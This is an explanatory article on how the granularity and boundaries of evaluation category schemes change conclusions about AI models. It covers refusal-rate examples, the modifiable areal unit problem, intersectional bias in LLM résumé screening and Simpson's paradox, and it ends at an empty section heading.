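# How the granularity of category schemes changes conclusions about model behavior

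## What a category scheme does to an evaluation result

To evaluate an AI model, evaluators run it on a fixed set of cases, such as exam questions, programming tasks, dangerous requests or conversations with different kinds of people, and score what it does on each one. They sort the cases into categories and usually publish a number for each category, or one number that combines them all, rather than the score for each case. The set of categories is the *category scheme*. Its *granularity* is how finely it divides the cases, from a few broad categories (coarse) to many narrow ones (fine).

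The conclusions readers draw about a model often depend on the category scheme, mostly for arithmetic reasons. Evaluators label each case, average the scores within each label, and then either compare the averages or combine them into an overall score. Changing the labels can therefore change the conclusion, even though every individual score stays the same.

### One set of results under three schemes

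Suppose a safety test contains 1,000 harmful requests, each about fraud or weapons and written in English or Swahili. The *refusal rate* is the share of these requests that the model refuses. The invented results below are split into *leaf categories*, the most detailed categories the labels allow.

| Leaf category | Requests | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, English | 500 | 450 | 90% |
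| Fraud, Swahili | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Weapons, English | 300 | 294 | 98% |
| Weapons, Swahili | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All requests | 1,000 | 854 | 85.4% |

The evaluators could publish these results by topic, by language, or by both at once. The *gap* below is the difference between the highest and lowest category results under a given scheme.

| Scheme | Refusal rates | Gap | Case-weighted average | Category-weighted average |
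|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Fraud 85%, weapons 86% | 1 point | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| Language | English 93%, Swahili 55% | 38 points | 85.4% | 74.0% |
| Topic and language | 90%, 60%, 98%, 50% | 48 points | 85.4% | 74.5% |

Someone who sees only the topic scheme will conclude that the model is about equally careful with fraud and weapons, and may not investigate further. The language scheme suggests a serious weakness in Swahili. When the results are split by both topic and language into four categories, the most urgent problem seems to be weapons requests in Swahili, because the model complies with half of them.

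*Merging* joins categories into a broader one, as in going from the four-category scheme to either of the others. *Splitting* reverses this by dividing a category into narrower ones. Neither changes any of the 1,000 underlying scores.

The last two columns show overall scores calculated in two ways. A *case-weighted average* counts every test case equally, so it is 854 out of 1,000 under any scheme that puts each case in exactly one category. A *category-weighted average* counts every category equally, regardless of how many cases it contains. Under the four-category scheme, one Swahili request therefore counts five times as much as one English request about fraud. A case-weighted average describes the model well if real requests arrive in the same mix as the test's, but the test's mix may only reflect which requests were easy to collect. A category-weighted average keeps a large category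 from dominating the score, but the result depends on the scheme.

The two averages differ only when large categories have systematically higher or lower rates than small ones, as they do here, where the English categories are both larger and safer. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, found such a difference in real census data for Washington, D.C. The non-white share of the population was 69% for the city as a whole, but it averaged 72% over the city's 188 census tracts and 56% over its 27 zip code areas. The share of residents aged 65 or over varied much less, staying between 11.5% and 13.1% under every scheme Wong tried.

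### Why merging cannot widen a gap

The rate of a merged category is the weighted average of the rates of its parts, with the number of cases as weights. For two parts with n₁ and n₂ cases and rates p₁ and p₂:

$$p_{\text{merged}} = \frac{n_1 p_1 + n_2 p_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

For English requests this gives (500 × 90% + 300 × 98%) / 800 = 93%, as in the table. The merged score depends on the mix of cases as well as the rate in each category. If two models face different mixes, one can score higher in every category and still score lower once the categories are merged, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

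A merged category's rate is a weighted average of the original categories' rates, so it can't be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. Merging therefore never widens the gap between the highest and lowest rates, and splitting never narrows it. In the example, merging the two topics reduces the gap from 48 points to 38, and merging the two languages reduces it from 48 points to 1.

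This holds for the *true* gap, meaning the gap between the rates the model would show on an unlimited supply of such requests, as long as the mix within each merged category stays fixed. One scheme must also be a merged version of the other. The topic and language schemes are both merged versions of the four-category scheme, but neither is a merged version of the other, so we can't tell from this argument which has the larger gap.

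Gaps measured with category schemes of different granularity are not directly comparable. If one developer reports a gap of 5 points across 4 categories and another reports 20 points across 40, nobody can tell from those figures which model behaves more evenly. The second developer might get below 5 points by merging categories, without retraining the model.

### How precise a category's rate is

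So far the argument has treated the rates as exact. They are estimates, and they get worse as categories get smaller. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of questions that the evaluators might have asked. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. The *standard error* measures the typical size of that variation. For a rate p based on n independent cases it is

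$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of the 90% rate for the 500 English fraud requests is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. For the 50% rate for the 100 Swahili weapons requests, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which is about 3 points for the first rate and about 10 for the second.

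The standard error of the difference between two separate categories is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The 38-point gap between English and Swahili has a standard error of 3.6 points, so it is far too large to be due to sampling error. The 1-point gap between topics has a standard error of 2.3 points and could easily be due to chance. The finding that looked most urgent was that in Swahili the model is worse on weapons (50%) than on fraud (60%). That 10-point gap has a standard error of 7 points and a 95% interval from about −4 to 24 points, so the test has not shown that topic matters in Swahili. The four-category scheme does support a topic difference in English, where the gap between 98% and 90% is about five standard errors.

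If a set of cases is split into k equal categories with the same rate, each category's standard error is √k times that of the whole set. If the evaluators divided these 1,000 requests into 40 categories of 25, a category with a refusal rate of 85% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the whole set. Estimated gaps between categories therefore tend to grow with the number of categories, even when the true rates are all the same.

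The formula can also understate the standard error because it assumes independent cases. Test questions are often related, such as several questions about one passage or one question in many languages. Miller compared the simple method with one that accounts for related questions, using Anthropic models' results on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The standard error was 0.44 points with the simple method and 1.34 after accounting for shared passages. A category of 100 requests made up of ten requests in ten wordings each may hold little more information than ten distinct requests.

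Even reported differences between whole models may be due to chance, although samples for whole models are usually much larger than those for any one category. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, re-analyzed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models on the leaderboard were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

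### How many categories, and where the boundaries fall

The topic scheme and the language scheme have the same granularity, with two categories each, yet one shows a gap of 1 point and the other a gap of 38. So whoever designs a scheme has to choose both how many categories to have and where to put the boundaries between them, and it is easy to confuse these two choices.

Geographers faced both choices long before anyone evaluated a language model, because census offices publish data by area and someone has to draw the areas. They call the number of areas *scale* and the placing of the boundaries *zoning*. Mennis (2019), in *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, illustrates zoning with ten points scattered over a square. One division into four areas puts two or three points in each. Another puts four points in each of two areas, two in the third and none in the last.

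This difficulty is generally called the *modifiable areal unit problem*, in which results computed from areas change when someone redraws the areas. Wong writes that Gehlke and Biehl had noticed parts of it by 1934 and that Openshaw and Taylor named it in 1979. Openshaw and Taylor's study is still the standard demonstration. They computed the correlation, across the 99 counties of Iowa, between the Republican share of the vote and the share of residents over 65. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together.) They then merged the counties into six larger units in several different ways and recomputed the correlation each time.

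| Grouping of the Iowa counties | Number of units | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Counties, no merging | 99 | 0.35 |
| Congressional districts | 6 | 0.27 |
| Districts proposed by Republicans | 6 | 0.48 |
| Districts proposed by Democrats | 6 | 0.63 |
| Functional regions | 6 | 0.71 |
| Urban and rural regional types | 6 | 0.86 |

Granularity is constant from the second row down, so the boundaries alone change the correlation from 0.27 to 0.86. Openshaw and Taylor then generated many other groupings. At many levels of granularity, the correlations ranged from −0.999 to 0.999. With 72 units, the range was narrower, from −0.579 to 0.927.

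Openshaw and Taylor did not check whether anyone would adopt the groupings that produced those extremes. As *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* points out, the distributions of their results peaked at or near the original correlation, so a grouping picked at random would usually not have been very misleading. The full range is better evidence of what someone looking for a particular answer could find. The table is more worrying because its rows are groupings that people had ordinary reasons to use.

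Merging can only shrink a true gap, but it can raise or lower a correlation. It often raises it, because merging averages away the variation within each unit and leaves only the differences between units. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* cites Robinson (1950), who correlated race with illiteracy in the United States. The correlation was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for the large regions the census calls divisions.

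Changing the category scheme can even reverse the sign of a result. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, simulated observations on a grid, merged the cells into blocks of various sizes and shifted the block boundaries by one cell at a time. In one set of runs, a variable had a significant negative association with the outcome before merging and a significant positive one under most of the merged schemes. They also correlated population density with the 2020 Democratic vote, state by state, and got values from nearly −1 across Idaho's congressional districts to nearly 1 across Minnesota's. The Idaho figure deserves less weight than its size suggests, because Idaho has only two districts and a straight line always fits two points perfectly. Coarse schemes carry a similar risk, because a strong pattern is easy to get with very few categories.

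Researchers have changed their practice little despite knowing about the problem, even in the fields that study it. *Incorporating geography into a new generalized theoretical and statistical framework* cites a review that found only about 1% of publications using this kind of data acknowledged the problem.

People who evaluate models have, if anything, more freedom than geographers. Counties in a district normally have to touch, but evaluators can group any categories together, even fraud and weapons. The four leaf categories in the invented test can be merged into two in seven ways, and the gap ranges from 1 point to 39 across those seven schemes. Ten leaf categories can be merged into three in 9,330 ways. Most of those schemes would be hard to justify, but a few defensible ones are enough to give an evaluator a choice of conclusions.

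## How merging identity groups hides differences

Evaluators who check a model for bias often compare women with men and, separately, Black people with white people. Each of these *single-attribute comparisons* averages over all other attributes, so it can hide how the model treats an *intersectional group*, meaning a group defined by two or more attributes, such as Black women.

### Black women at General Motors

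In the 1970s, five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs at its St. Louis plant. The company laid off its most recent hires first, and it had only just begun to hire Black women in any number. The Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), reports that the company employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970, and hired 6 Black women for hourly production jobs in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974 it cut the plant's workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, and all the Black women in production except the janitor lost their jobs.

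In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc*, the plaintiffs argued that a seniority rule prolonged the effects of past discrimination against Black women in particular. In May 1976 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refused to hear the claim in that form. The judge wrote that they could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both." He found no sex discrimination, partly because General Motors had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, though those women were white. He thought the race claim was viable but wanted to join it to another lawsuit about race at the company, and dismissed it when the court hearing that lawsuit refused. The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept the district court's reasoning, though it upheld part of the outcome on other grounds.

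The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) used the case to introduce intersectionality in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*. She argued that courts were judging sex discrimination by what happened to white women and race discrimination by what happened to Black men. An employer that hired many white women and Black men could pass both tests without hiring any Black women. Crenshaw also made a stronger claim, that the experience of Black women is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism." Evaluators can measure whether the combined effect of race and sex on a model's treatment of a group exceeds the sum of their separate effects, and the answer considerably affects what single-attribute comparisons can hide.

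Crenshaw does more than ask for finer categories. She also discusses *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, in which a Black woman wanted to represent all women at the company and use statistics on all women and all Black employees. The court restricted her to statistics on Black women. There were so few of them that promoting two would have brought their share of supervisors up to the expected level, so the court saw no proof of discrimination. Unlike the plaintiffs in the General Motors case, who lost because the categories were too coarse, Moore lost partly because hers was too fine to give a usable sample.

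In AI, the best-known early result of this kind is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The systems made more errors on women than on men, and more on darker-skinned people than on lighter-skinned people, so comparing by sex or skin type alone would still have revealed a problem, but a smaller one. Merging groups hides more when the two effects run in opposite directions.

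### Opposite effects that cancel

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. To make the résumés, they split real ones for 20 entry-level jobs into work histories, education and skills, and recombined these at random. They then gave each résumé a random name that signaled the applicant's sex and race. Since everything else was random, a consistent difference in average scores between groups had to come from the names.

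An and colleagues split the résumés equally among Black women, white women, Black men and white men. Relative to white men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, white women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower. The researchers also reported three coarser comparisons, all of which we can reproduce almost exactly from the four group results by assuming equal group sizes and setting white men at zero.

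| Comparison | Calculation | Result | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or Black candidates vs. white men | (0.379 + 0.223 − 0.303) / 3 | 0.0997 | 0.099 |
| Women vs. men | (0.379 + 0.223) / 2 − (−0.303 + 0) / 2 | 0.4525 | 0.452 |
| Black vs. white candidates | (0.379 − 0.303) / 2 − (0.223 + 0) / 2 | −0.0735 | −0.074 |

Black men had the lowest scores of any group, but the top row doesn't show their penalty because the "women or Black" category combines them with two groups of women who scored higher. Someone who saw only that row would conclude that GPT-3.5 slightly favors minorities.

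The bottom row shows *cancellation*, in which opposite effects in two subgroups average to little or nothing. A Black name lowered the score by 0.303 among men but raised it by 0.156 (0.379 − 0.223) among women. The average effect is −0.0735, about a quarter the size of the effect on men and opposite in sign to the effect on women.

When opposite effects cancel, the combined difference can also fail a significance test, even in a large sample. Across 361,000 résumés, the penalty for Black men had a p-value below 0.001. The overall race difference, which averaged two opposite effects, had a p-value below 0.1 but not below the usual 0.05. An auditor who compared only Black and white candidates could therefore have reported no significant racial bias.

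An average drop of 0.3 points out of 100 can affect who passes a hiring cutoff. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so the drop is equivalent to moving about 6 résumés in every 100 down by one step, and some of those will fall below the cutoff. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. An and colleagues estimate that, compared with white men, Black men would then be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass, Black women 1.7 points more likely and white women 1.4 points more likely. Merging the groups by race as before gives a gap of only 0.55 points between Black and white applicants.

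GPT-3.5 is an old model, but An and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b for the version of the paper that *PNAS Nexus* published in 2025. According to the abstract, the models favored women, "many" were biased against Black men, and the effects on hiring were roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. The researchers' own summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), says that all five models scored women higher and that "most" scored Black men lower than white men, but a few lines later it calls the patterns consistent across all five. The safer reading is that all five models favored women in this test and that a penalty for Black men was common.

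### What single-attribute comparisons leave out

Could a careful reader have worked out the four group results from the two single-attribute comparisons? Only partly. Write BW, WW, BM and WM for the average scores of Black women, white women, Black men and white men, and suppose the groups are the same size. The sex gap S (women minus men) and the race gap R (Black minus white) are

$$S = \frac{BW + WW}{2} - \frac{BM + WM}{2}, \qquad R = \frac{BW + BM}{2} - \frac{WW + WM}{2}$$

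Together with the overall average, that makes three known numbers, but there are four unknown group scores. The missing piece is the *interaction*, which is how much the effect of race differs between women and men:

$$I = (BW - WW) - (BM - WM)$$

If the interaction (I) is zero, the effects of sex (S) and race (R) add up, and the single-attribute comparisons are enough to calculate every difference between the groups. If it isn't, those comparisons give some differences correctly and others incorrectly. The difference between Black women and white men always equals S + R. For GPT-3.5 that is 0.4525 − 0.0735 = 0.379, which is correct. But the difference between Black men and white men equals R − I/2, so calculating it requires knowing I.

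The interaction in the GPT-3.5 results is 0.156 − (−0.303) = 0.459, about as large as the sex gap itself. This is what happens if we ignore it:

| Group, relative to white men | Predicted by adding the two gaps | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +0.379 |
| White women | +0.452 | +0.223 |
| Black men | −0.074 | −0.303 |

The prediction ranks white women first, when Black women were first, and it puts the penalty for Black men at about a quarter of its actual size.

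In principle the interaction can hide everything. Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a rule that accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. With four groups of equal size, the acceptance rates are as follows:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| White | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

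Both single-attribute gaps are zero, but the gap between the four groups is the largest possible. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, because a rule can look fair for the groups an auditor checks while being unfair to the subgroups within them. This can happen unintentionally when a developer trains a model to equalize rates only by race and by sex, which leaves the rates for combinations of the two unconstrained. Kearns and colleagues then designed algorithms that search for the disadvantaged subgroups.

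The example is artificial, and real interactions are usually much smaller. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how common interactions are. They argue that many audits report intersectional bias when two separate effects have merely added up, because the usual criterion is whether a model treats a combined group worse than it treats either attribute alone. Suppose that, compared with a Hindu man, a model attributes 3 more points of anxiety to a Hindu woman and 4 more points of depression to a Muslim man. If the effects add, a Muslim woman gets both, and her overall distance from the Hindu man is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The audit flags her group because 5 is more than either 3 or 4, even though the two separate effects fully explain the difference.

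Rahul and colleagues instead predicted each group's results by adding up the effects of all its attributes, then measured how far the actual results were from the prediction. They created 10,000 fictitious Indian people with varying gender identity, age, sexual orientation, social class, caste and religion, and had 13 open models answer 82 questionnaire items about each one. In an average model, the usual criterion flagged 7.1% of the 738 combinations of two identities (about 52), and the new one flagged 3.0%. Only about nine combinations per model met both criteria. The interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation was the largest in all 13 models.

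The researchers almost missed an interaction between caste and class because their main sample contained too few people with some combinations of the two. When they changed only those two attributes in otherwise identical descriptions, they found an interaction in 12 of the 13 models, so the 3.0% figure may be too low. In synthetic data where they had planted interactions, the method found 84% of them. Their measure also covers any difference in the traits a model attributes to people, whether or not it harms anyone.

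If most identities do combine additively, single-attribute comparisons are less misleading than the General Motors case suggests, but they still understate the worst gap. Suppose a model scores women 10 points below men and Black people 10 points below white people, with no interaction. Black women then score 20 points below white men, twice the gap that either single-attribute comparison shows. A reader who knows the effects are additive can calculate the 20-point gap, but establishing that they are additive requires data on the combined groups.

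### When the obvious guess is wrong

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) gives an example where adding up the separate results for race and gender points to the wrong group. Wilson and Caliskan tested three *embedding models*, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. An employer could use one to rank résumés by similarity to a job description. They added names to more than 500 real résumés, ranked them for jobs in nine occupations, and counted the top 10% for each job as selected. Each comparison between groups has 27 tests, one for each pairing of model and occupation. The table gives the share of tests in which each group had a significant advantage.

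| Comparison | First group favored | Second group favored | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White vs. Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men vs. women | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men vs. white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| Black men vs. Black women | 14.8% | 66.7% | 18.5% |
| White women vs. Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| White men vs. Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

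Black men fared worst. They lost to white men in every test and to Black women in two thirds of them. The top two rows hide this, because they show that the models usually favored white names over Black ones and men over women, which would suggest that Black women fared worst. Wilson and Caliskan tested only pairs that shared a race or a sex, so they did not compare Black women with white men, or Black men with white women.

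In this table, the models favored men overall, yet within each race they favored women more often than men. That would be impossible if these were average scores for groups of equal size. But each test took the top 10% of a different pool of résumés, so the cutoff varied between tests, and the percentages count significant results regardless of how large each difference was. One possible explanation is that white names filled most of the top 10% in the mixed pool, so the overall comparison of men and women mainly reflected white men and white women near the very top. Whatever the cause, the weighted-average formula from the previous section applies to rates and averages, not to counts of significant tests.

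The race result also depends on how common the names are. In the main tests, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black names, to reflect the makeup of the US population. When they used equally common names, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The tests of intersectional groups used the names chosen to reflect the population, so the rarity of the Black names might partly explain the finding about Black men.

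### Broad racial categories

Merging can also hide differences along a single attribute, because "Asian" and "Black" are already merged categories. American hospital data, for example, typically codes both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian." *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) used 418,000 American emergency department visits to test how well five clinical risk scores predicted three outcomes for 26 narrower groups. The scores' accuracy differed significantly among the narrower groups within a broad category, and it often varied more within the broad categories than between them.

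A similar calculation for GPT-3.5's résumé scores shows how much a category scheme can leave out. The variance of the four group averages, which measures how spread out they are, is the sum of the variance between a scheme's categories and the variance within them. Sorting the groups by sex captures 78% of the variance, while sorting them by race captures 2%. The other 98% is within the categories "Black" and "white," so reporting the results by race would hide it.

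Movva and colleagues found that the differences arose because the narrower groups had different rates of the outcomes, different medical characteristics, and different relationships between those characteristics and the outcomes. The last reason is the most troublesome, because a score that fits the average Asian patient may then fit neither Indian nor Chinese patients well. These risk scores are much simpler than language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but recording only a broad category is a problem for both.

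Some audits of language models use a category even broader than "Asian." Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models evaluating job candidates slightly favored women and "non-White" candidates. A small advantage for non-white candidates as a whole could hide a disadvantage for some of them, as could the "women or Black" result for GPT-3.5.

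Finer categories help only if the model can tell them apart. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added Arab and Native American applicants to the groups that hiring audits usually include, and signaled identity with affiliations and languages as well as names. They asked four models to identify the applicant's group. The models recognized Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants at least 98.5% of the time, but Native American applicants only 48% of the time and white applicants 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. If an audit finds no bias against Native American applicants, one reason may be that the model did not recognize them as Native American.

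### Do newer models show the same patterns?

The race and sex results from the largest recent hiring audit don't show whether newer models still penalize Black men. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 would call applicants for a phone interview. Each model compared 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a typically Black or a typically white name. GPT-3.5 accepted applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 newer models significantly favored white names, and nine significantly favored Black names, or seven after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favored men by 1.92 percentage points, while ten of the twelve newer models with results for sex favored women.

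These are all single-attribute comparisons. Gao and colleagues created applicants who were Black women, Black men, white women and white men, so they could have reported results for all four groups, but they published only the gaps by race and by sex. A model that favored Black women and penalized Black men could appear neutral in their results, or even appear to favor Black applicants. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap by race or by sex, which looks like the best result in the study, but fairness gerrymandering would produce the same two numbers.

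The small overall race gaps may hide differences that cancel out. GPT-oss-120b had a race gap of only 0.16 percentage points, but its decision changed with the name in 2,803 of the 24,024 pairs, or 11.7%. The white applicant got the interview in 1,382 of these pairs and the Black applicant in 1,421. GPT-5.4-mini's decision changed in 7.4% of pairs, again split almost evenly. Some of these changes may be noise, since models can answer identical requests differently, and others may reflect particular names. It would be easy to check whether the changes also differ by sex.

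Studies also disagree about which gender GPT-3.5 favors. An and colleagues asked it to score full résumés and found that it favored women. Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no about a specific job posting and found that it favored men, although it answered yes for 91% of applicants. Keita and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary, and all five gave the male version of a résumé a higher average estimate, by 1% to 3%. Their résumés also described men and women in stereotypical terms ("decisive" or "empathetic"), which accounts for part of the gap.

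| Audit | What the models did | Women vs. men | Black vs. white | Intersectional groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues (GPT-3.5) | Scored résumés | Favored women | Slightly favored white candidates | Black men lowest |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Ranked résumés | Usually favored men | Favored white names | Black men lowest |
| Gao and colleagues (newer models) | Accepted or rejected | Mostly favored women | Favored Black names or neither | Not reported |
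| Keita and colleagues | Estimated salaries | Favored men | Varied by model | Men higher in every racial group |

The type of output seems to matter about as much as the applicants' identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran in which models judged applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, and switching between rating and ranking had effects about as large as those of the names. The low scores of Black men, found in two large studies of models from 2024 or earlier, may therefore not hold for language models in general.

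Splitting groups doesn't always reveal new differences. In the salary study, every model favored men over women in all six racial groups, so the overall gender comparison had the correct direction for each group. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how models justify decisions about people from different groups and found no significant extra disparity for combined identities on any of eight measures. But it had only 35 cases for combined identities, compared with 75 to 145 for single attributes, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

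Effects can also cancel out across individual questions. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took questions from existing bias tests and added a second attribute, turning "female employee" into "older female employee," for example, without changing the correct answer. They gave both versions to ten models. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the added attribute caused some new errors and removed some old ones, even where the average score hardly moved. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. If the extra word makes it fail 45 of those but fixes 45 of the 100 it had missed, its score is still 90%, although the outcome changed on 90 questions. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models' ranking varied with the number of attributes in the question, which matters to anyone choosing a model by its score.

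Even when an evaluation uses intersectional groups, averaging over situations can hide a bias. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) used BBQ, a test of social bias in which only some questions give enough information to answer them. Bias scores were low on the questions without enough information, the kind most earlier intersectional studies had used. On the questions with enough information, the models leaned strongly toward stereotypes about combinations of race and gender.

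Bias can also depend on the wording of a job advertisement. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026), six small open models rated how well jobs suited equally qualified male and female candidates. Words like "competitive" and "decisive" in the advertisement lowered the ratings for women, and words like "collaborative" and "supportive" partly reversed the penalty. An average over both kinds of advertisement would understate the bias against women in the first kind, and would change with the mix of advertisements.

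## How the mix of cases changes which model looks better

Simpson's paradox, in which one model or group does better in every category but worse overall, can happen only when the two being compared have different mixes of cases. The usual example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley.

### The Berkeley admissions figures

For fall 1973, Berkeley's graduate programs admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell investigated the gap in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975). Because each department made its own decisions, they compared men with women department by department. Few departments had a significant gap, and about as many of those favored women as favored men. These are the figures for the six largest departments:

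| Department | Male applicants | Men admitted | Female applicants | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62.1% | 108 | 82.4% |
| B | 560 | 63.0% | 25 | 68.0% |
| C | 325 | 36.9% | 593 | 34.1% |
| D | 417 | 33.1% | 375 | 34.9% |
| E | 191 | 27.7% | 393 | 23.9% |
| F | 373 | 5.9% | 341 | 7.0% |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments, but their overall rate was 14 points lower. Just over half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. If we give both sexes the same mix by weighting each department by its total number of applicants, the overall admission rate is 38.7% for men and 43.0% for women.

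The Berkeley admissions data are a loose example of Simpson's paradox. In a strict case, every department would have favored women, but men did slightly better in departments C and E.

### When to merge and when to separate

Both comparisons at Berkeley are arithmetically correct. The comparison within departments is better for judging whether admissions committees treated women unfairly, since a committee can't admit people who applied to other departments. The merged figures are better for judging whether women had a lower chance of getting into Berkeley at all. Bickel and colleagues thought that women's upbringing and schooling had steered them toward crowded, poorly funded fields. If so, a comparison within departments leaves out part of the disadvantage.

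The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2014) that no purely statistical rule can determine which of the two comparisons to use. Either one can be right for the same table of numbers, depending on what caused what.

Suppose a company's usage logs record how often two models complete a task successfully. The figures are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
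| Easy tasks | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Hard tasks | 540 of 900 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| All tasks | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |

If staff send their hard tasks to model A because they trust it more, difficulty affects both which model gets a task and whether the model succeeds, which makes it a *confounder*. The merged comparison then reflects how staff use the models more than how well the models perform. A company choosing one model for all its work should compare them within each level of difficulty, or give both the same mix. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, A would succeed 77.5% of the time and B 70%.

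Suppose instead that the two categories are "the model tested its code before submitting it" and "it didn't." Testing is part of the model's behavior and may be why one model succeeds more often. A category like this, which the model influences and which in turn affects the result, is a *mediator*. Comparing the models only on tested submissions would leave out the benefit of testing more often, so the merged comparison is the better guide to which model to use.

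It therefore helps to check first whether the category was settled before the model acted. In a single request, language and topic usually are, but the length of a conversation or the number of steps an agent takes usually isn't. Difficulty is sometimes settled beforehand and sometimes not. When a company adopts a better model, its staff may start attempting harder tasks, which may lower the success rate. The new model would then look better at each difficulty level but fail more often across all tasks. Both results would be correct, but neither would measure how much more work the staff got done.

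### Why a fixed test cannot produce a reversal

On most benchmarks every model answers the same questions, which rules out Simpson's paradox. Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the average scores of models A and B in category $k$, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that category in the overall score. The weights are the same for both models, none is negative, and they add up to 1. The difference between the overall scores is

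$$S_A - S_B = \sum_k w_k a_k - \sum_k w_k b_k = \sum_k w_k (a_k - b_k)$$

If A wins in every category, each difference $a_k - b_k$ is positive. At least one weight is also positive, so the weighted sum of the differences is positive and A wins overall. This holds for a case-weighted average, a category-weighted average and any other average that uses the same weights for both models.

In a true reversal, the models must have different weights. Write $u_k$ for the share of A's cases in category $k$ and $v_k$ for the share of B's. Then

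$$S_A - S_B = \sum_k u_k (a_k - b_k) + \sum_k (u_k - v_k)\, b_k$$

The first sum is A's advantage on its own mix of cases, and the second is the effect of the difference in mix. In the usage logs, A's advantage is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5 points. The difference in mix contributes −0.8 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = −32 points, which leaves A 22.5 points behind overall.

This can easily happen in usage logs, and also on a site like Chatbot Arena, where users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Each vote is a fair comparison because both models answer the same prompt. But a model's rating combines votes on many prompts against many opponents, and a model added last month may have had more programming questions than one added last year. Assigning models at random evens out the mix of prompts at any one time, but not between periods.

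Changing the category weights in a fixed test can still change which model ranks higher if each model does better in some categories. With two categories, suppose A leads by $d_1$ points in the first and B leads by $d_2$ in the second. A leads overall only if the first category makes up more than $d_2/(d_1 + d_2)$ of the test. For example, if A is 4 points better at mathematics and 8 points worse at programming, A leads only if mathematics makes up more than two thirds of the test. People who choose different weights simply disagree about how much each category matters.

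### A bias study that invokes Simpson's paradox

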